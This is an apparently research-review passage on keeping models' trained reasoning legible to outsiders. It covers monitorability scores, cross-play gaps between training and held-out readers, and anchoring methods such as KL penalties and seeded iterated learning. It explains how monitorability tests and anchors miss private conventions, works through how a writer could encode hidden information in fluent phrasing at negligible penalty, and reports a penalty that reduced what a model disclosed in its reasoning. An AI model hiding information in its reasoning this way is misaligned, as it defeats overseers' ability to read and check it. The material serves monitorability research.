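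*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a standard score for how easy a model's reasoning is to follow. A grading model, calibrated against human ratings, would rate how well a person with the same language abilities as the user could follow the reasoning without outside help, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Companies would report the average for different types of task, using tasks that the model solves. An earlier version, from July 2026, would have measured the share of reasoning tokens that counted as human language.

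Davies and Bearman say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence about legibility but define and test it differently. Only Google DeepMind reports it in the proposed form. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with earlier Claude models, for example, can show a trend within one company but not whether Claude's reasoning is easier to read than Gemini's.

A common scale would make strange language easier to track, but it would detect partner-specific conventions poorly. The caption "Mike has a hat", which had a private meaning in Lazaridou and colleagues' game, would presumably score 4. A grader may also follow shorthand that people can't, and calibration will reveal this only if people have rated text containing such shorthand. Averages can also hide failures, since the average is still 3.8 if 95% of texts score 4 and the rest are unintelligible.

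### What people can do, and what they say

Human accuracy is the most direct measure of clarity. Researchers also need to measure time, because people may reach the same judgement with much more effort. Time alone can mislead, since a persuasive wrong solution can produce quick, confident mistakes. Easy problems, like those in Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second test, also make clarity harder to measure because people barely need the text.

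Asking people how clear a text seems takes less work but tests something else. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested five models on calculating medical values from 100 patient notes. They removed explicit answers from each model's reasoning, then gave it to all five models. The table shows how accurate the models were when given reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, two of the five.

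| Reader | No reasoning | GPT-OSS's reasoning | DAPO's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10% | 26% | 31% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 18% | 44% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 44% | 41% |
| Average | 29% | 39% | 38% |

The two writers' reasoning helped the model readers about equally, but 15 researchers in computer science and healthcare rated GPT-OSS's steps as much less clear. Tests with model readers can therefore fail to reveal a difference that people notice. The researchers only rated the reasoning, because many lacked the medical knowledge to use it, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-OSS's reasoning would have led them to worse answers.

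### The nearest studies

No published study appears to have trained a writer with one weak reader and then compared that reader with several held-out models and with people. Kirchner and colleagues tested people but no held-out models. Vaduguru and colleagues tested people and one held-out model, but their speaker only named pictures, and the listener it trained with was another version of the same model rather than a weaker one.

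The closest training experiment on reasoning is by Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to solve mathematics problems, cut off each solution at a random point between 30% and 90%, and gave the first part to a frozen Qwen2.5 3B. The reward was

R = 0.1 · A + F + T

where A is 1 if the writer's own answer is right, T is 1 if the reader finishes the problem correctly, and F rewards the required format. Success with a reader therefore counted ten times as much as the writer's own success.

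The writer's partial solutions became more useful to a frozen reader than those of a model trained only for correct answers. Late in training, the correctness-only model's partial solutions became less useful even though its accuracy held steady, which is a good reason to measure usefulness and accuracy separately. But in every test where Lee and colleagues name the reader, it is the one used in training, Qwen2.5 3B, and no people took part. The gain could come from clearer reasoning, a better fit with that reader, or both.

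In another experiment, they came very close to testing whether a trained message is clear to other readers. They trained separate writers with Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B as the reader. Giving each writer's text to all three readers would have produced nine scores and a cross-play gap, but they report only how well each writer solved problems by itself, with accuracies of 77.0%, 77.6% and 74.0%.

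Pal and colleagues trained two small models without a reader, rewarding correct answers, and then gave the models' reasoning to five other models. Readers given reasoning from Llama 3.2 3B were accurate 25% of the time before it was trained and 44% afterwards. Readers given the other model's reasoning stayed at about 30% accuracy, but they gave the same answer as one another much more often (39% of the time, up from 11%). Readers can therefore agree more often without understanding the problem any better.

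### A direct test

A direct test could start by training several copies of one model, each with a different weak reader but the same problems and reward. The readers should come from different developers. If a reader also learns during training, a copy of it from another run makes a good held-out reader, because the two differ only in their training history. At least one model and a group of people should take no part in any of the training.

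Every reader then judges new solutions by every writer, including the untrained one. Half the solutions should be right and half wrong, so that guessing scores 50%, and researchers should report the two halves separately. Otherwise, a reader that has learned to accept everything its writer produces might appear to understand it. The scores below are invented.

| Writer | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Held-out model D | People |
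|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| Trained with A | 84 | 84 | 77 | 79 | 76 |
| Trained with B | 71 | 93 | 75 | 79 | 77 |
| Trained with C | 70 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 75 |

Excluding human readers, the cross-play gap is 84 − (84 + 77 + 79)/3, or 4 points, for the writer trained with A and 18 points for the writer trained with B. But B is a better reader than A, scoring 75 on the untrained writer's solutions where A scored 60, so the larger gap doesn't by itself show that the second writer is far more partner-specific.

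Subtracting each reader's score on the untrained writer's solutions corrects for this. *WST* (2025) builds a similar correction into its reward by comparing a student model's results with and without the teacher's instructions.

| Writer | Gap before correction | Gain with training reader | Average gain with other models | Corrected gap | Change for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with A | 4 | 24 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
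| Trained with B | 18 | 18 | 10 | 8 | −3 |
| Trained with C | 9 | 22 | 10 | 12 | −5 |

All three writers now show a gap, and the order has reversed. The correction isn't perfect, because B started at 75 and had little room to improve. Measured in log-odds, which allow for this, B's gain from 75% to 93% (1.49) is larger than A's from 60% to 84% (1.25). Some readers may also benefit more than others from any improvement in clarity. To cancel that out, researchers can compare two writers and their readers directly:

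G = ½ · (s_AA + s_BB − s_AB − s_BA)

where s_AB is the score of reader B on solutions by the writer trained with A. Here G is (84 + 93 − 84 − 71)/2, or 11 points. A reader that gains more from every trained writer raises one positive and one negative term equally, and so does a writer that is clearer to everyone. What remains is the advantage of matching a writer with its own training reader.

The last column shows that people lost between 3 and 5 points with each trained writer, while held-out models gained about 10. A test with models alone would suggest that training had made the text clearer in general, with some extra benefit for the training reader. But all the writers might have learned to leave out steps that every model fills in and people don't. Testing more models wouldn't reveal this convention if they all shared it.

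A gap in the table can have several causes. People might have done worse because the solutions grew longer and they ran out of time, and a held-out model might have scored lower because the style was unfamiliar. Researchers could give people more time, or rewrite a suspicious phrase in plain words and see whose scores change. If the rewrite raises every reader's score except the training reader's, the phrase probably carried a meaning that only the training reader had learned.

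Held-out readers should also judge the text before they see any worked examples from its writer, so that they can't learn the convention first. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives another reason to test reading separately from studying. It scored explanations of a model's answers both by having a judge model read them and by training a smaller model on them. For explanations built from templates, the two sets of scores were only weakly or even negatively correlated.

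The part of the test that uses only models would need little computation. Lee and colleagues mainly used eight GPUs, and their reader added only about 7% to the computation at each training step. The part that uses human readers would be more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 76% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,700 independent judgements for each writer, and more if each person judges many solutions. Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgements, so a study of that size is feasible.

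## Methods for keeping trained language readable to outsiders

If held-out readers do worse than the training reader, a developer can tie the writer's text to human writing, keep returning the writer to good examples, give the reader several jobs at once, or train with different readers. Researchers worked out most of these methods between 2019 and 2021, using networks that are tiny by current standards. They wanted to prevent all kinds of language drift, so it often takes extra reasoning to see which partner-specific conventions a method would leave in place.

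### Staying close to human text

An anchor is anything in training that ties a model's language to human usage, and the KL penalty is the most common one. The developers of a language model for research on catalysts, described in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), added it so that reinforcement learning would not degrade the model's language or teach it to exploit the reward. The exact penalty is a sum over every text the model might write. Nobody can calculate that, so developers estimate it from the texts the model does write. For a text z of T tokens written for problem x, their estimate is

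K = (1/T) · Σₜ log [ P_new(zₜ | x, earlier tokens) / P_old(zₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Dividing by T weakens the penalty on a single odd phrase in a long solution, and a small private convention could well take that form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 400-token solution contains one phrase that the model now always uses at that point and would previously have used 1% of the time. The phrase contributes log 100, or about 4.6. Averaged over 400 tokens and multiplied by a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.0001. If the developer summed over the tokens instead, it would be about 0.046. Training would therefore keep a phrase that raises the reward by 0.01 under the averaged penalty but not under the summed one.

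A language-model reward is a looser constraint. It gives the writer extra reward for text to which an ordinary language model, which is not shown the problem, assigns a high probability. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested this with a translation game in which a sender translated French captions into English and a receiver translated the English into German. Both networks had first been trained to translate using TED talks. The researchers then trained them together on captions for 30,000 photographs and rewarded the sender when the receiver gave the correct German caption a high probability. This reward did not measure the quality of the English.

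Each photograph also had an English caption written by a person, so the researchers could measure the drift. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. In some runs they also rewarded the sender if a separate model could pick out the right photograph from its English. With both anchors, the sender's reward was

R = log P(German | English) + β₁ · log P(English) + β₂ · log P(photograph | English)

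| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the receiver learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no anchor | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Language model trained on Wikipedia | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, with photographs | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Language model trained on captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| The same, with photographs | 26.2 | 27.9 |

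Without an anchor, the German improved while the English got much worse. In one run, the sender wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". No training text had linked the two words. The receiver still correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for child, but any other reader of English would have misunderstood it.

The language-model reward helped mainly with grammar. When the human translation contained the word "to", the unanchored sender also used it 22% of the time, and the language-model reward raised this to 55%. The rate for nouns barely changed (38% to 39%), and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. For a photograph of an old man in a black jacket, the sender with the language-model reward wrote a fairly fluent caption that left out the colour, while the sender that also had the photographs included "black". Adding the photographs made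 the text slightly less probable as English but closer to what people had written.

Fluent text can still be a code because the language model scores how common a sentence is, regardless of the situation. Suppose "First, we list the costs" and "We begin with the costs" are equally common. A writer could use one when its answer is above 100 and the other when it isn't, without changing its language-model reward. The KL penalty would increase, because the reference model is also conditioned on the problem. If the reference model would have used each opening half the time, always picking the one the code requires adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence for the whole text. At a coefficient of 0.01, the total penalty is about 0.007, so the code survives if it raises the reward by more than that.

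The photographs helped because they tied the words to something outside the conversation. "Punk" does not describe a picture of a toddler, and Lee, Cho and Kiela saw no such swaps once they rewarded both fluency and fit with the photograph. But a picture can only expose a false description. The caption "Mike has a hat" had a second meaning for Lazaridou and colleagues' listener, but it would have passed because it was true. In mathematics, a program that recalculates each line could play a similar role, but it would catch wrong steps and not missing ones.

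The writer can also adapt to the anchor itself. Senders trained with the language-model reward used far too many quotation marks, which are common in the texts that language models learn from and rare in captions. A language model trained on captions preserved much more of the English than one trained on Wikipedia. For legibility training, this suggests anchoring the writer to proofs and explanations written by people, rather than to general prose.

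### Going back to earlier or human examples

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, borrowed an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns its language from a limited number of examples produced by the one before. Regular patterns are easy to pick up from a few examples, and irregular ones tend to disappear. The researchers start from a writer that already knows a human language, which they call the student, and repeat four steps:

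1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with the reader for a short time, using the reward.
3. Have the teacher write messages, and briefly train the student to imitate them.
4. Let the reader adjust to the new student.

The student learns only from the teacher's messages, not directly from the reward, and its training stops before it can memorise the oddities in those messages. In most rounds, an ordinary language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, as the theory predicts.

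In the translation game, training on the reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Limiting the length of the English reduced that drop to 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. These figures come from a different training technique than Lee, Cho and Kiela used, so only the differences within each study are comparable.

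If the teacher trains too briefly, the imitation keeps undoing the teacher's progress, and if it trains for too long, its language has already drifted by the time the student copies it. The method also protects the language only while it is in use. When Lu and colleagues switched some runs to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score dropped sharply each time while the German score kept improving. A developer who keeps a model's language readable in one stage of training can therefore lose that readability in the next.

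A simpler alternative is to keep training on human examples alongside the reward. The loss is then

L = L_task + α · L_human

where L_human is low if the model gives human translations a high probability. With α at 0.1, the German improved nearly as much as with seeded iterated learning, but the English drifted. With α at 5, the English scored 1.2 points higher than with seeded iterated learning and the German 3.6 points lower.

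A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found a more serious problem with this mixture. In repeated runs, the English score held up well, then suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed the collapse. At around the same time, the task and the human examples began to push the sender's weights in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that this conflict caused the collapse, though they don't know how. A readability test halfway through such a run would not have detected the problem.

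Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but although its sender wrote probable English, it gave a lower probability to translations written by people. The researchers therefore combined the two methods by training the teacher on both the task and the human examples, while the student still only imitated the teacher. The combination did not collapse, kept the German score about as high, and gave the best English score of the methods compared. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as the mixture had before collapsing.

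These methods work best against irregular habits, but a convention can be regular. A student could learn to write "punk" for every child, or never to show the last addition, from a handful of examples. The teacher's short training gives such rules little time to form, but the imitation step does not filter out one that has formed. The model that matched captions to photographs found the right photograph about as often after seeded iterated learning as before it, so the method preserved meaning without improving it, and rare words still drifted.

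The two studies included no human readers. The nearest evidence comes from Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that people had more trouble understanding a speaker trained on both human captions and the reward than one trained only on captions.

### One reader with several jobs

A word is harder to repurpose if several people need it for different things. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, turned this observation into a training method and proved that it works in a small signalling game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes a button. The triangle calls for red and the square for blue. Let i be the probability that the instructor gives the right command in its ordinary sense, and e the probability that the executor takes a command in its ordinary sense. Training on the shared reward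 changes them at these rates:

rate of change of i = e − ½

rate of change of e = i − ½

The instructor and executor each adapt to the other. Suppose the instructor uses words in their English sense with probability i = 0.2, and the executor interprets them that way with probability e = 0.7. At first, the instructor improves at a rate of 0.2 while the executor gets worse at a rate of 0.3. Adding the two equations shows that i + e − 1 moves further from zero in whichever direction it starts. Here it starts at −0.1, so both probabilities end at zero, and the pair plays perfectly while using "push red" to mean blue.

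Now add a second game with the opposite rule, in which the triangle calls for blue. It has its own instructor but shares the executor. Let i₁ and i₂ be the probabilities that the two instructors say "push red" for a triangle. The rates become

rate of change of i₁ = e − ½

rate of change of i₂ = ½ − e

rate of change of e = i₁ − i₂

If both instructors start at 0.2, their effects on the executor cancel and e stays at 0.7 for the moment. Since e is above one half, the first instructor says "push red" more often and the second less often, so i₁ exceeds i₂ and e rises. The instructors have to learn the executor's language, because no change to it would suit both. Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor always keeps the ordinary meaning if e starts above one half and the instructors start out alike. The proof covers only agents this simple and two tasks that are exact opposites.

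They also tried the method in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The instructor chose from the 500 commands people gave most often in recorded games, so every message was fluent. The executor controlled the units. Both models first learned from human games and then trained together to win. In the multitask version, one executor served three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units were strong. The table shows how often the pair won under the original rules.

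| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With an instructor that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| One set, three times as many games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets, three times as many games each | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because those executors played the same total number of games. Training on three sets of rules lowered the executor's score with its own instructor by about ten points and raised its score with the humanlike instructor by 1.5. The cross-play gap fell from 28 points to 16, mainly because the executor scored lower with its own instructor. Part of each gap is presumably due to worse strategy rather than language, because the humanlike instructor had never trained to win.

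A more direct measure was how often the executor built a different unit from the one it was told to build. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all commands, came to 2.98 with one set of rules and 1.98 with three. "Swordman" changed meaning more than other words did. Spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that built them when told to build swordmen won more games, but that substitution doesn't always help when the rules vary.

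A mistake that helped under every set of rules would survive, though. In legibility training, using a verifier that judged mathematics, computer code and medical explanations would discourage a shorthand that helps only in arithmetic, but not a habit that works in all three, such as leaving out the final check. The method also matters only if the reader learns, since a frozen reader can't change how it interprets a word.

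### More readers, new readers and different readers

Using several readers is the most obvious remedy for a convention that suits only one. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) gives this reason for training one speaker with many listeners, and cites research suggesting that people also drop partner-specific language when it has no advantage. But averaging over readers doesn't automatically remove a private habit. If the habit helps one of n readers by g points and costs each of the others h points, the average score rises whenever

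g > (n − 1) · h

With four readers, a writing habit that raises one reader's score by 20 points and lowers each of the others by 5 raises the average by 1.25 points. If the habit doesn't affect the other scores, it raises the average for any number of readers, although the gain shrinks as readers are added. A developer could instead reward the writer according to its lowest score from any reader, but a single very weak reader would then determine how everything has to be written. The writer also shouldn't be able to tell which reader will score its text, because it could otherwise learn a separate code for each.

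Early experiments with populations were disappointing. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports that making a population larger did not consistently improve its language. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), researchers regularly replaced listeners with untrained ones and measured how easily newcomers could learn the resulting language. The language was easiest to learn when they replaced a lone listener, harder when they replaced listeners in a group of two, harder still in a group of ten, and hardest when they never replaced the listener. In a group of ten, one newcomer hardly affects the speaker's reward, so training puts little pressure on the speaker to make its language easier to learn.

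All these listeners learned the speaker's language from scratch, so the results measure how easily a listener can learn a code, not whether an outsider can already read it. The same is true of the listeners that Rita and colleagues restarted. Readers that already know a human language and don't adapt would be a harder test for the writer.

*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies the conventions of an agent's training partners. Other-play uses relabelled versions of a game to discourage private codes. This paper uses the same relabellings to expose an agent to many codes, so that it learns to work out which one its partner uses. In a demonstration game, two players each choose one of ten levers in each of two rounds and earn a point whenever they match. One agent trained with five partners, each of whom stuck to a different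 lever. It averaged 1.2 points with these partners but only 0.6 with partners covering all ten levers, because it had never learned to follow anyone to the other five. An agent trained with relabelled partners averaged 1.1 with both groups.

In the Hanabi experiments, the colours were relabelled. The partners were 13 agents trained by self-play with the SAD method, and the scores are for partners held out of training.

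| Training partners | Ordinary training | With relabelled colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| 11 | 14.69 | 16.34 |

Going from one partner to six helped more than relabelling did, and six relabelled partners were about as good as 11 ordinary ones. The agents also did better with partners trained by some other methods, but worse with one group that relies heavily on explicit colour hints. Colours had meant something different to each relabelled partner, so the agents had learned to give colour hints much less often. Training with varied partners can therefore teach an agent to use a good public signal less.

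Text offers fewer opportunities of this kind. A developer can rename variables or reorder independent steps, but can't relabel English words without making the text unreadable. In the first round of the lever game, no amount of training raised the agent's chance of matching an unknown partner above one in ten. By the second round, the agent has seen what its partner does. The writer of a finished proof is always in the position of the first-round agent, because it gets no sign of what the reader has understood.

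Few experiments have tried varied readers with current language models. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) argues that training agents together assumes a fixed team, and that agents more urgently need to cooperate with partners they have never trained with. In the closest experiment, *Compositional RL* (2026) rewarded a small model for improving the joint result of a team of open models. The small model remained useful under two methods of combining the team's work that it had not trained with, while models trained in other ways gave erratic results. It also improved a team of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

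That is encouraging, but the score measured the team's performance, so a good idea in awkward prose may count for as much as a clear explanation. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a writer to produce partial solutions that a frozen reader could finish. They used three different readers, but only one in each run. No published experiment appears to have trained a writer with a mixture of readers and then tested whether outsiders find its solutions clearer.

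### Which habits would get through

The methods would catch different habits. The table shows what each would be expected to catch, given how it works, because nobody has compared them on the same task. The odd string might be "zelk oo", and the new meaning might be "punk" used for a child.

| Method | Odd string of tokens | Ordinary word with a new meaning | Step that models fill in and people don't |
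|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model reward | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| KL penalty | Stops it | Usually stops it | Misses it if the original model often skipped the step |
| Seeded iterated learning | Probably stops it | May pass it on | Passes it on |
| One reader with several jobs | Little effect | Stops it if the jobs need the ordinary meaning | Misses it |
| Several frozen readers | Stops it unless it works on all of them | Usually stops it | Misses it |

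Combining methods helps with the first two habits. For example, a KL penalty with several frozen readers would leave little room for gibberish or for words with changed meanings. Reranking, as in Lazaridou and colleagues' best speakers, would also stop gibberish. The missing step is harder to prevent because it involves no strange wording, and every model reader that can supply the step still gives the writer a full score when it is left out.

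Adding more model readers helps only if they don't all share the same habits. But language models learn from much the same web pages, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones. Sullivan and Koller averaged over three small models from different developers to approximate an ordinary human reader, reasoning that three models are very unlikely to have drifted to the same point. That is reasonable for drift caused by chance, but not for habits that all three learned from the same source.

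In the researchers' experiments, reinforcement learning made Qwen runs much better at reading one another than imitation did, but it hardly helped the three outside models to read them. A developer who tested only with other copies of Qwen would have overestimated how much outsiders benefited. Part of the improvement may reflect better readers rather than a shared style, because reinforcement learning also made the Qwen runs more accurate, but most of the difference remained when the researchers compared runs of similar accuracy.

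### What the remedies cost

Sullivan and Koller's theorem implies that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could in principle reach. But in the translation game, the anchored senders did better at the task than the unanchored one. The best of them, which had the photographs and a language model trained on both Wikipedia and captions, reached a German score of 28.1, against 24.5 without an anchor. The two results are compatible because real training stops well short of the best possible reward, and an anchor can steer it away from many useless messages. Sullivan and Koller expect the reward lost to a given limit to depend on the task.

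The effect of rewarding a reader's success on accuracy also varies between models. When Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way, it answered 77.0% of competition problems correctly, against 76.2% for a model rewarded only for its own answers. With a Llama model, the same method lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.0%. But the Llama model became more consistent, scoring 63.4% when the most common of its 64 answers to each problem counted, against 59.8% for the model trained only on correctness. A separate translator, like Kim and Lee's, avoids most of the loss in accuracy, but it still learns from a particular verifier and needs the same protections.

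Penalising a model's writing can reduce what the model discloses in it, which is worse than lowering accuracy. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported this effect from an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning.

Human readers are the most expensive addition, but only they would reliably catch omitted steps that all models fill in. They can't score every attempt during training, but they could compare solutions from a few points in a run, which would also catch a late collapse like the one in the translation game. If they also helped choose which version of the model to keep, the final test would need different people, because these readers would no longer be held out.
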